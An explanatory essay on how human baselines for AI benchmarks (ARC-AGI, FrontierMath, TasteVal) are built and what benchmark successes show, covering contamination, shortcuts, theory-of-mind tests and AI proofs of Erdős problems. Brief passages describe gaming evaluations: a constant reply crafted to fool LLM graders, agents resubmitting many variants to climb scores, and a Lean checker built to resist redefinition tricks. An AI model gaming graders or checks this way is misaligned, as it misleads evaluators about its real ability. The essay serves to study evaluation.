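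Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, measured how much people's accuracy depends on the conditions of a test. They took 960 questions about images from ten benchmarks and reduced each to a choice between two answers. Sometimes participants saw the image for 80 milliseconds and read the question only afterwards. At other times they read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked. Accuracy was 67% after a glimpse and 81% with unlimited time. Of the 20 AI models that answered the same questions, 13 did better than people given a glimpse, but 6 did better than people given unlimited time. Kang and colleagues recommend unlimited time as the standard, since it comes closest to how researchers test models. People can do better than they did under that standard, though. Participants couldn't zoom in, and on a benchmark about small details in large images they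 scored 61%, whereas the published human score is 99%.

The last step, combining everyone's results, can matter more than all the others. For example, ten people might attempt the same ten puzzles, with each person solving six puzzles and each puzzle solved by six people. The average score and the best individual score are then both 60%. But if "humans" get credit for every puzzle that somebody solved, or even for every puzzle that most people solved, their score is 100%.

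The study with 517 participants did something similar. Each problem had 20 attempts, and the "human" score on it was the 80th percentile, roughly the score that the best fifth of attempts reached. The researchers meant this to represent the average engaged person. But if a quarter of people solve each problem and the rest fail, the average person scores 25%, while the "human" score is 100%. The higher score may be a fair correction if most of those who failed weren't trying, but it grossly exaggerates the average person's ability if they were.

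### The first ARC benchmark

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids in which an unstated rule turns one grid into the other. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet wanted the puzzles to need almost no prior knowledge, so that ordinary people could solve them and AI systems couldn't rely on memorised facts. The ARC Prize foundation now runs competitions on this benchmark, known as ARC-AGI-1, and its successors.

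*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people tried the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and scored 97% and 98%. This is good evidence that people can solve the puzzles, but little evidence of how people in general would score. Even if the two had been chosen at random, the reasoning in the previous section would support only the claim that more than about 22% of people could score that high.

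LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024), in *H-ARC*, tested far more people, recruiting 1,729 crowd workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Of these, 946 each got five random puzzles from the 400 in the public evaluation set, with no time limit and up to three tries per puzzle. Workers earned $10, plus $1 if they had solved a randomly chosen puzzle and described the solution adequately.

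| Tries allowed | Average success rate | Puzzles that at least one worker solved |
|---|---|---|
| One | 47.8% | 95.8% |
| Two | 60.2% | 97.8% |
| Three | 64.2% | 98.8% |

One study of one set of ARC puzzles yields human scores from 48% to 99%. AI systems usually get two tries at each puzzle, and the comparable human average, also with two tries, is 60.2%. The highest figure, 98.8%, means that for 395 of the 400 puzzles, at least one of the ten or so people who tried it found the solution. No individual earned that score, since each worker saw only five puzzles.

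Even the average of 64.2% is uncertain, because 242 of the 946 workers left before finishing. It would have been 55.9% if they had failed all their remaining puzzles and 68.9% if they had solved them all, though LeGris and colleagues consider both extremes unrealistic. Individual results also varied widely, with about a third of the workers solving every puzzle they tried and one in six solving none.

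To explain why the crowd workers did so much worse than the two testers, Chollet and colleagues point to differences in who takes part, how motivated people are, how long they have and what software they use. Puzzle difficulty doesn't explain the gap, because they report that the public evaluation set, which the crowd workers took, is generally easier than the private set the testers took.

In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% on another hidden set of ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and 88% with much more computing power. Both scores are above the crowd workers' average and below the two testers' scores. People could therefore claim or deny that AI had overtaken humans at these puzzles, depending on which human score they used.

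### What "100%" means on ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025, with harder puzzles and its own human study. ARC Prize invited 407 people to 90-minute sessions in a conference room, where each worked alone at a computer. They received $115 to $150 for attending and $5 for each task they solved. Under the heading "Humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2", ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) explains that at least two people had to solve each task in two tries or fewer. On average, about nine or ten people attempted each task.

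So 100% isn't anybody's score. The participants attempted about 33 test grids each, out of a pool of more than 1,800. The same study has also produced several averages:

| Human score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 100% | Share of tasks in the benchmark that at least two people solved |
| 75% | Average success rate, calculated task by task |
| 66% | Share of attempted test grids that people solved |
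| 62% | Share of all 13,405 recorded attempts that succeeded, including attempts at tasks that ARC Prize later dropped |
| 60% | Average given at the launch in March 2025 |
| About 53% | Estimate for the tasks on which ARC Prize ranks AI systems |

*New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 'Significantly Raises the Bar for AI'* (Johnivan, 2025) reports the 60% figure, along with a cost of $17 per task. The 53% estimate comes from a chart in which Chollet and colleagues plot how many people solved each task. For the 120 "semi-private" tasks, which ARC Prize uses to rank commercial AI systems, the average seems to be about 4.8 people, which is 53% of nine people or 48% of ten. The higher averages may include the public training tasks, where ARC Prize put tasks that most people found easy.

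Some features of the study probably lowered the averages. Looking at a task for more than five seconds counted as an attempt. Participants had 90 minutes and earned $5 per solution, so they could earn more by skipping hard tasks for easier ones. When ARC Prize offered similar payments in its next study, a few participants did this. ARC Prize excluded their sessions and said they had misunderstood the incentives, but they seem to have understood them correctly.

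The 100% figure has a different weakness. ARC Prize discarded every candidate task that failed its two-person rule, so people were bound to have solved 100% of the tasks that remained. Some of those tasks may be too hard for nearly everyone. Suppose that only one person in nine can solve a task, and nine people attempt it. The chance that none succeeds is (8/9)<sup>9</sup>, or about 35%. The chance that exactly one succeeds is 9 × (1/9) × (8/9)<sup>8</sup>, or about 39%. This leaves about a 26% chance that two or more succeed and the task enters the benchmark as one that humans can solve.

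| Share of people who can solve a task | Chance that at least two of nine testers solve it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 7% |
| 11% (one in nine) | 26% |
| 25% | 70% |
| 50% | 98% |

Selection also makes the surviving tasks look easier than they are. If a large pool contains tasks that only one person in nine can solve, those that pass the rule will average about 2.3 successful testers out of nine. That is an apparent success rate of 26%, more than twice the true rate. Choosing high-scoring players had the same effect in the online version of Ayumu's number game. It isn't clear how many very hard tasks got into ARC-AGI-2 this way, but the chart shows more than 300 candidates that failed the rule, so the pool probably contained quite a few very hard tasks.

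Puzzle designers need to know that someone who hasn't seen the answer can find it, and two independent solutions are good evidence of that. Two such solutions for every task support the claim that some people can solve each one, but not that most people can, or that any one person can solve them all.

This distinction now affects how we should describe the best AI systems. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry in ARC Prize's competition scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks in December 2026. That score is far above every human average in the table, so AI would seem to be behind people only if we compared it with the 100% figure.

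### The third ARC benchmark and its moving baseline

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, consists of 135 simple video games without instructions. Players have to discover by experiment what the controls do and how to win. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize tested nearly 500 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco and paid them much as before. They could play each game only once, for at most 30 minutes. A game qualified if at least two of about ten players completed every level, and ARC Prize sent the other games back to their developers for changes. Luck can't explain many of these successes, because the designers also required that random play complete a level at most once in 10,000 attempts.

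ARC Prize again describes its benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, as 100% solvable by humans, but most individual results are much lower. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games. Players completed the whole game in 145 of 342 plays (42%). One game accounts for 54 of the plays, but weighting every game equally raises the figure only to 45%. In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half the players finished. ARC Prize also designed the public games to be easier than the private ones, which it uses for its official AI scores.

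Completing a game is a strict criterion. Only two of 14 players finished the game code-named bp35, but at least ten got through six or more of its nine levels. A typical player failed to finish most games but usually learned something about how they worked.

An AI system's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many actions it takes as well as on how many levels it completes. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the AI completes it in *a* actions, its score for that level is

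(*h* / *a*)<sup>2</sup>

up to a cap. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. ARC Prize squares the ratio because a plain ratio would still give half marks to a system that took twice as many actions. Later levels count for more, and a level that the AI doesn't complete scores zero.

At launch, *h* came from the second-best of ten first-time players, The Decoder reported. In April 2026, ARC Prize changed it to the median player, partly because a single lucky choice early in a level could give someone an unbeatable result. The term "median" is misleading because, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, it covers only players who completed the level, and when their number is even, it is the slower of the two middle players. For example, if four people finish, the baseline is the third-fastest.

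Suppose that ten people play a level, six fail, and the others finish in 20, 25, 40 and 60 actions. The baseline is 25 actions under the original rule and 40 under the current one, so an AI that finishes in 50 actions would score 25% under the original rule and 64% under the current one. The ten people would average about 34% under the current rule, if we count the six failures as zero and ignore the small bonus for beating the baseline. If only two of the ten finish, the two rules give the same baseline, because both use the slower finisher's number of actions.

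momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, objects that ARC Prize defines humans as scoring 100% without calculating what the average person would score. momom2 puts that average at roughly 40–80%, a rough estimate from the published graphs. The criticism is fair, but it wouldn't have changed the conclusion when the benchmark came out. The leading AI models then scored below 1%, far behind an average person by any of these estimates.

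ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels in one harness. The baseline includes only testers who finished, so the comparison understates the model's advantage over a typical tester.

### Eight teams against one model

Epoch AI, a research group that studies progress in AI, faced the problem of combining results when it looked for a human baseline on its benchmark FrontierMath. The benchmark contains 300 mathematics problems, from upper-undergraduate level to some that challenge Fields Medalists. In 2025, Epoch AI invited about forty exceptional undergraduates and experts to a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They formed eight teams of four or five and had four and a half hours for 23 problems. They could search the internet and write code, but couldn't use AI. The best teams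 won prizes of up to $1,000, and the other participants got $150 each.

The teams solved 19% of the problems on average. OpenAI's o4-mini-medium, then the leading model on FrontierMath, solved five problems, or 22%. Together, the eight teams solved eight problems, or 35%, counting any problem that at least one team solved. The model therefore scored higher than the average team but lower than the eight teams combined. Its lead over the average team was less than one problem, so Epoch AI sensibly treated that comparison as roughly a tie.

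Counting a problem as solved if any team solved it gives humans eight attempts. Evaluators call this pass@8, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts. If every team has a chance *p* of solving a problem, and the teams succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of them solves it is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>8</sup>

With *p* at 10%, this comes to 57%. The model had only one attempt at each problem, so setting its 22% against the humans' 35% compares one attempt with eight.

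In the competition, pooling helped less than the formula would predict. If each team had had an independent 19% chance of solving each problem, the eight teams together would have solved about 81% of them. They solved only 35%, so the teams must mostly have solved the same problems.

Pooling also corrects for expertise that individual teams lack. About fifteen of the problems were in specialised fields, and no team had experts in all of those fields. A team without a topologist may fail a topology problem because of how Epoch AI assigned people to teams, and this counts as a human failure in the average. But pooling also adds extra attempts. Epoch AI concluded that the human score on these problems should lie between the team average and the pooled score, at around 20–30%.

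This result is even harder to apply to the whole benchmark, because research-level problems made up 70% of the competition but only 40% of FrontierMath. When Epoch AI reweighted the results to match the full benchmark, the average team's score rose to about 30% and the pooled score to 52%. But the same adjustment gave the model a predicted score of 37%, and it actually scored 19% on the full benchmark. Epoch AI suspected that the easier problems in the competition were easier than others of the same grade. Its final estimate of 30–50% for humans is therefore quite uncertain.

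The model and the participants also spent different amounts of time on the problems. The model took between 5 and 20 minutes per problem, while participants who answered a survey had spent about 40 minutes on their favourite one. Epoch AI thought that people might do substantially better with more time. A baseline from a four-and-a-half-hour contest measures what strong mathematicians can do in that time, which may be much less than they could do in a week.

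### Which standard answers which question

Several proposals would make human baselines easier to compare. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), recommends a demographically representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary education. People and AI systems would get the same instructions, answer formats and tools. For each of ten broad abilities, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, the result would be the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms.

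Requiring a secondary education raises the baseline because it excludes many of the world's adults. Burnell and colleagues justify the requirement by saying that real-world tasks often need knowledge from formal education. They would regard a system that beats the median on all ten abilities as matching at least half of the sample. Most people would not meet that standard. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. The real share would be larger, since people who are good at one thing are often good at others. To say that a system matches nearly everyone in the sample, Burnell and colleagues would require it to reach the 99th percentile on every ability.

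Romero and colleagues would use the whole world's population as the reference. They define the difficulty of a question as

*L* = −log<sub>*B*</sub>(*p*)

where *p* is the share of people in the world who would answer it correctly and *B* is a base that they estimate for each ability. If *B* is 10, one person in ten can answer a question at level 1, and one in a hundred can answer a question at level 2. A score on this scale has the same meaning for any test, and it doesn't become useless when everyone starts getting full marks on an old benchmark.

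But nobody has given these questions to a random sample of humanity. Romero and colleagues start from the results of existing tests, including international school assessments, and use a language model to estimate how the world's population would do, given its ages, schooling, health and languages. When they checked their methods on samples with known results, the best one predicted a whole sample's results fairly accurately from those of a subgroup. That doesn't show that the estimates hold for groups that none of the tests covered.

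For specialised work, the general population is a poor standard because nearly everyone would score zero, so the usual comparison is with skilled professionals. Romero and colleagues cite a benchmark of PhD-level science questions on which experts in the field average about 70% and recent models score 85–88%. The evaluation organisation METR rates software tasks by how long an engineer needs to complete them. Romero and colleagues find this approach promising but warn that the engineers are again a biased sample.

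*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses the best expert attempt on each task as its human baseline. The benchmark tests how well a researcher designs AI experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed AI system writes the code. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts for eight tasks, with at least two for each, and paid them to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. The best experts needed 2.3 times as much computing time as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 to reach comparable scores (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

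That comparison favored the humans, because it set the model's average over six runs on each task against the best of two or more human results. This makes the model's lead more convincing. But the best human score tends to rise with the number of people who try. If experts' scores follow a bell curve, the best of two will be about 0.6 standard deviations above the average expert, the best of three about 0.8 and the best of ten about 1.5. With 24 experts spread over eight tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn can show that the model beat several well-prepared specialists, but not that it would beat the best in the world.

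The right standard depends on what someone wants to know:

| Question | Suitable human standard | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Does this puzzle have a solution that people can find? | Two or more independent solvers | Tells us little about most people |
| Is the system better than most adults? | Median of a representative sample | Recruiting one is expensive |
| How rare is this level of ability? | Scale for the world's population | Relies on estimates for untested people |
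| Can the system do a professional's work? | Professionals with their usual tools and time | Few experts are available, and those who agree may be unusual |
| Has the system overtaken top experts? | Best attempt by well-prepared experts | Rises with the number of experts |
| Can the system do what a whole field can do? | Pooled results of many people | Gives humans many attempts unless the system gets as many |

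An employer who wants to replace a translator with an AI system should compare it with translators, even if most adults can't translate. Someone worried about misuse needs to know whose help a system could replace. If it gives laboratory advice that only specialists could otherwise provide, it should be compared with specialists, and its failure on a puzzle that most adults can solve is no reason to worry less.

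### How well reports describe their baselines

Readers can choose the right comparison only if they know where the human score came from. Kang and colleagues examined 101 reports that introduced benchmarks for questions about images. Of these, 52 gave no human baseline, and 28 of the other 49 didn't say how many people took part. Only one report stated a time limit for its participants, and only one gave the screen resolution, although either can change what people see. The studies themselves may have been careful, as Kang and colleagues point out, but readers can't tell from the reports.

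Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed human baselines in AI evaluation more broadly. According to Romero and colleagues' summary, the problems Wei's team found were small or convenience samples, differences between the questions that humans and models answered, and no information about uncertainty. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites the same review for the further problem that developers may describe a model as "above human average" without saying how expert the humans were.

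McCaslin and colleagues propose a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. A developer that uses a human baseline should describe who took part and how it recruited them, give statistics for their performance, explain any differences between their test and the AI's, and say what it did to get their best performance. A developer without a human baseline should explain why one wasn't suitable or feasible and offer another comparison. The standard also covers other parts of an evaluation. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three leading developers' model reports from spring 2025 with the full standard and found noticeable gaps.

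The missing details would often fit in a sentence. LeGris and colleagues' result for the first ARC benchmark could read: "946 crowd workers, paid $10 for five puzzles, solved 64% of them on average within three tries, or between 56% and 69% allowing for those who dropped out." Readers could then tell that 64% isn't an expert baseline, or a baseline for an AI system that gets only one try.

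## What a success shows

A person or an AI system can beat a well-chosen human baseline without having the ability that the test's name suggests. Kevin, the man from the first section who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries, could sort a whole table of vases correctly and still lack that ability. Harding and Sharadin describe some ways this could happen. He might be lucky, or he might remember the labels from having seen the same vases before. Or he might be separating well-preserved vases from damaged ones, in a collection where the damaged ones happen to be the forgeries.

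### Right answers without the ability

As with the museum's visitors, a longer test would soon rule out luck, but not the other two explanations. Language models can memorise test answers that appear in their training data, a problem known as contamination. Harding and Sharadin give the example of a dataset used to test causal reasoning. It consists of pairs of quantities, such as altitude and temperature, and the task is to say which one affects the other. GPT-4 had memorised most of the dataset, so a high score on it would be poor evidence that the model can work out what causes what.

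A system can do well on a test by using shortcuts. One example is BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, which scored well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from some premises. McCoy and colleagues found in 2019 that three crude rules could largely explain its scores. One was to accept any conclusion that shares enough words with the premises. This rule usually gives the right answer, but it wrongly accepts that "The judge thanked the lawyer" follows from "The judge was thanked by the lawyer". BERT's performance dropped when the researchers tested it on examples where the rules give the wrong answer.

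A system can also get a high score by exploiting the way a test is graded. Many benchmarks use a second language model as the grader. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers built a "model" that gave the same reply to every question, in a format designed to confuse such graders. It fooled even advanced graders like GPT-4 about 80% of the time. In another test, made up of machine-learning assignments, participants could submit preliminary solutions and see their scores. People had too little time to make much use of this, but the AI systems could submit many slightly different versions and keep whichever scored best, so their scores partly reflect how fast they could try things.

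### From one right answer to an ability

Harding and Sharadin reach their definition of a capability by correcting a naive test. In the naive test, an evaluator chooses a question and the conditions for asking it, asks the model once, and credits the model with the ability if the answer is right.

To show what is wrong with this, they imagine a program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random. UNIFORM will very occasionally write anything that a language model can write, so by the naive test it can translate French or prove a theorem. The first repair is to require reliable success over a range of suitable questions. How reliable the model has to be depends on the ability. A single instance of hate speech, for example, may be enough to worry about.

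The second repair allows for the difference between competence and performance, since neither dim lighting nor a badly worded prompt removes an ability. On this view, a model can do X if it reliably does X under at least some conditions. Harding and Sharadin believe most machine-learning researchers think of capabilities this way.

But a Kevin who has memorised the vases also meets that definition, so a final condition is needed to exclude coincidental successes. The full definition is that a model can do X if, under some set of conditions and across the relevant questions, it reliably succeeds at X whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing X. The shorthand for output directed at doing X is that the model "tries" to do X, which does not imply that it has a will or intentions.

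They also propose a test of whether a model is trying. Its output should change when a relevant detail of the task changes, and stay the same when an irrelevant one does.

Suppose a user asks a model what 23 + 34 is, and it answers 57. If it is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, and asking for "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. Now suppose the user had first told the model to output 57 whatever the question. The answer is still correct, but it will stay at 57 when 23 becomes 24, so the model isn't adding. In a third case, the user tells the model to answer every question with a random whole number from 50 to 60, and it happens to pick 57. The answer will probably change when the user writes "plus" instead of "+", although the sum is the same. One rewording might not reveal this, since the model has a one in eleven chance of picking 57 again, but the chance of it picking 57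 after each of three rewordings is one in 1,331.

The model can try and fail. If it always gives a sum that is one too high, its answers still depend on the right details. A model that multiplied the numbers would also respond to the change from 23 to 24 and ignore the change to "plus", so passing these two checks doesn't distinguish addition from multiplication. Harding and Sharadin suggest looking for changes that separate the explanations. For instance, replacing 23 + 34 with 24 + 33 leaves the sum at 57 but raises the product from 782 to 792.

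To evaluate a model by this definition, researchers would ask it many questions under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs that aren't attempts, and measure how often the rest succeed. If a model is given 100 sums, refuses 40 and gets 57 of the other 60 right, it succeeds on 57% of the questions but 95% of its attempts. The 95% figure is a better guide to whether the model can add, while the 57% figure is a better guide to how useful it would be as a calculator. If the model had attempted only two sums, getting both right would be weak evidence that it can add, and Harding and Sharadin advise caution in such cases.

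They admit that the test has several limits. It looks only at behaviour, so it can't distinguish between two abilities that produce the same behaviour under all conditions, as real understanding of language and a sufficiently good grasp of word statistics might. For some tasks, every change is relevant. Almost any change to a sentence, for example, alters its correct translation. It can be unclear how much rewording is needed to ensure that the model isn't relying on memorised text. Behaviour may never show which explanation is best, particularly for systems whose workings are as poorly understood as those of language models.

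Memorised answers aren't always a defect. If an auction house handles only vases Kevin has already seen, he can do the job there. Harding and Sharadin would credit him with an ability specific to that auction house, but not with the general ability to detect Ming forgeries. The same applies to a customer-service model that has memorised the answers to the only thirty questions it will ever receive.

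### Fresh questions, altered questions and controls

A success is evidence of an ability only to the extent that it would be unlikely without that ability. Suppose we think a model is equally likely to have the ability or to be using a shortcut. On ordinary questions, it would pass 95% of the time with the ability and 90% of the time with the shortcut. A pass would then raise the probability that it has the ability from 50% to only about 51% (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90)). If the questions were chosen so that the shortcut works only 10% of the time, and a model with the ability still passed 95% of the time, a pass would raise the probability to about 90%.

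Writing new questions is the most direct protection against memorised answers. Fodor cites a science benchmark on which GPT-4 correctly answered 65% of the physics questions taken from public sources, but only 26% of the new ones. The new questions may also have been harder, so memorisation may not explain the whole difference.

Altering old questions takes less work than writing new ones. One study changed the names and numbers in a well-known set of arithmetic problems, which lowered models' scores by 1 to 9 percentage points. Adding a remark that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer lowered scores by up to 65 points, and by 17 points for o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering. These results aren't evidence of the same weakness, because the first change mostly tests for memorised answers, while the second tests whether a model can tell which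 information matters.

It isn't obvious how different a question must be to count as new. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) points out that a familiar story with new names may still be contaminated in effect, because a model could have learned the pattern. But it would be unfair to demand complete novelty, since people also do better on problems that resemble ones they have met before. We accept school algebra exams as fair tests even though they use new numbers in familiar kinds of equation.

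Evaluators can also look for contamination directly. The developer can search the training data for the test questions. Outsiders usually have no access to that data, but they can give the model part of a dataset and see whether it can supply the rest. Researchers using such methods found that GPT-4 had learned five of seven public datasets well enough to imitate them accurately.

| Possible explanation of a success | Check | What the check can miss |
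|---|---|---|
| Luck | More questions | Any cause that persists from question to question |
| Memorised answers | Questions written after the model's training | A memorised pattern that fits the new questions |
| A shortcut | Questions on which the shortcut gives a wrong answer | Shortcuts that nobody has thought of |
| A fooled grader | Submitting a reply with no content; having people read the answers | Faults that the readers also overlook |

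### Theory of mind

One dispute about language models depended almost entirely on such controls. It concerned theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend. Psychologists often test this ability in children with stories about false beliefs. In one kind of story, Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the child has to say what Sam thinks is inside.

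In February 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 had solved 93% of 40 such tasks, which he compared to the performance of nine-year-olds. Within weeks, another psychologist, Tomer Ullman, showed that small changes to the stories could make the same model fail. When he made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, the model still answered that Sam believed the bag was full of chocolate. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, the output stayed the same when a relevant detail changed. Ullman argued that failures like this should outweigh a high average score.

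Kosinski added controls in the version he published in 2024. Each false-belief story came with three similar stories in which the character's belief was true, and with reversed versions of all four. A model got credit for a task only if it answered all 16 questions about these eight stories correctly. GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the tasks and GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-olds.

Much of GPT-3.5's fall from 93% to 20% may come from the stricter scoring, which requires all 16 answers to be correct, rather than from its having used a shortcut. A model that answers each question correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, will get all 16 right only about 19% of the time. GPT-4's 75% would correspond to about 98% on each question. The stricter test is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 wasn't simply repeating the label on the bag, but weaker evidence that GPT-3.5 was.

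Strachan and colleagues published a broader comparison in 2024, with 1,907 human participants and several kinds of test. People and the models both answered nearly all the false-belief questions correctly. In another test, a character says something hurtful, and the question is whether the speaker knew the fact that made it hurtful. Llama 2, a model from Meta, did better than people, while GPT-4 did worse. The researchers then wrote versions in which the speaker probably did know. Llama 2 still answered that the speaker hadn't known, so its high score had come from a bias toward that answer, which was correct in the original stories. GPT-4 had often declined to commit to an answer, but it did very well when the researchers asked which possibility was more likely, so its original score had understated its ability.

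Fodor, on the sceptical side, cites a study in which GPT-4 scored nearly 100% on some of the five variants of a false-belief task and zero on two others. Developers have long since replaced all these models. Tests of somewhat newer ones examined whether a model can use what it infers. In *SimpleToM*, which Gu and colleagues published in late 2024, a shopper picks up a sealed tube of crisps that have gone mouldy. Models such as GPT-4o could usually tell that the shopper didn't know about the mould, but they were much less reliable at predicting that she would pay for the crisps. OpenAI's o1-preview was better at predicting what she would do, but still not as good as it was at inferring what she knew. Whether "theory of mind" includes predicting behaviour depends partly on how the term is defined, which more false-belief tests can't settle.

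### Old solutions to open problems

Unsolved mathematics problems should be a safer test of real ability, because they have no published answers to memorise, provided they really are unsolved. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists on a website many of the thousands of questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025, Mark Sellke, who had recently joined OpenAI, and Mehtaab Sawhney used ChatGPT to search the literature for problems that the site listed as open. They found published solutions to ten and partial solutions to eleven more.

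In a post he later deleted, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom's website had listed the problems as "open", which meant only that he didn't know of a solution. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Bloom called Weil's claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", because the model had found papers that already contained the solutions.

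Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had taken answers from the internet and presented them as its own. That seems unfair, because Sawhney told Scientific American that he had been using ChatGPT to check the literature and that it had pointed him to a reference. The model did succeed at finding forgotten papers, which is a useful ability when even the keeper of the list has missed them. A month later, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) placed the work under the heading "Deep literature search".

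After that, anyone who announced an AI solution had to show that it was correct and new. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that on Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price thought they had the first fully autonomous solution. Within hours, another user of Bloom's site found that Erdős had settled the problem himself in 1977.

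Less than two weeks later they had a solution to another problem, number 728. An AI system called Aristotle wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) adds that a forum member with a good record of finding earlier solutions then looked for one and found none. This search is less conclusive than Lean's check of the proof's validity, because it could have missed an earlier solution.

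The proportion of correct solutions was low at first. Google DeepMind ran its Gemini model on 700 of the problems listed as open. Of the 200 candidate solutions it graded, only 13 (6.5%) were "meaningfully correct", according to *LeanMarathon* (2026), and most of those were already in the literature. Quanta Magazine counts four new solutions and nine old ones, while *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts five and eight. The latter also reports figures from a community register of AI work on Erdős problems. An AI system had worked more or less alone in about 60 cases where nobody had found comparable earlier work, and in slightly more than 60 where comparable work existed.

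A valid Lean proof may not solve the problem it was meant to solve. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that an AI agent resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems with Lean proofs. All the proofs were valid, but *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) found that the nine formal statements came from seven problems, of which the agent had unambiguously resolved four. Some of the other statements covered only part of a problem or a variant of it, and one depended on what Erdős had meant by "density".

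In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous claim from 1946 about points in a plane. Nine leading mathematicians commented on the proof and confirmed it was correct. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics. His proof is 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for a person to read. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks that they completed within a day. They confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly this statement, and that the proof is valid. They used several independent programs for the last check, so that an error in one wouldn't matter.

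These checks establish whether the proof is correct, but not who or what can produce such proofs. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge worked with Claude for months and guided it repeatedly. The proof therefore shows what an expert and a model can do together. By contrast, most of the 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026 came from a single prompt, so they are much better evidence of what a model can do alone.

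Adamczewski and Bloom designed their benchmark to remove most of this ambiguity. They chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and gave each model $300 to prove or disprove each one in Lean, without human help or internet access. The checking program was designed to resist cheating, such as redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial. GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures (3%), and the other four models resolved none. Bloom had picked some of the hardest and most interesting problems on his list, so even two are impressive. The score is only a lower limit on mathematical ability, because a model may find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean.

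Solving an open problem doesn't remove every doubt about whether a model relied on memory. Adamczewski and Bloom describe contamination as a spectrum, with a copied solution at one end and a new combination of known techniques near the other. But most human research also combines known techniques. When a model assembles published ideas into a proof that nobody had found, "memorised" isn't a good description of what it did.

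### From the test to the ability in its name

Even when a success isn't due to luck, leaks or shortcuts, it may be evidence of a narrower ability than the one claimed. This is the problem of construct validity. For *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About half were meant to measure abstract qualities, such as reasoning or harmlessness, that had no clear or agreed definition. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. Without these, it is hard to tell whether one model is better than another at the test, let alone at the ability the test is meant to measure.

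A success can be misleading when researchers choose questions because they are easy to obtain. Mathematics competitions that forbid calculators are a convenient source, but their problem-setters pick numbers that are easy to work with. A model could therefore do very well on a benchmark of such problems and still get 317 × 913 wrong. It would be more accurate to describe the ability as something like "solving competition problems with easy arithmetic".

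A high benchmark score may not show the intended ability if the answer key is faulty. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) tested 30 items from each of nine benchmarks on 117 people, covering subjects such as irony, moral judgment and theory of mind. On average, people agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether remarks were supportive, they agreed only 45% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing between the two options. A model that scored 95% on that test would have learned to predict official labels that people in the sample often rejected.

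What a test measures can also depend on who takes it. FrontierMath's creators said that the benchmark's problems demand deep understanding and creative insight. Fodor replies that this may be true for people but not for language models. Most adults would have to understand chess quite well to beat a grandmaster, whereas a computer can do it largely by fast calculation. He also cites a set of science questions in which the hardest gave human experts a much bigger advantage over non-experts, but models did about as well on those as on the easier ones. The questions that were harder for people were evidently not harder for models, so we can't assume that a model that answers the hard questions also has whatever people need for the easy ones.

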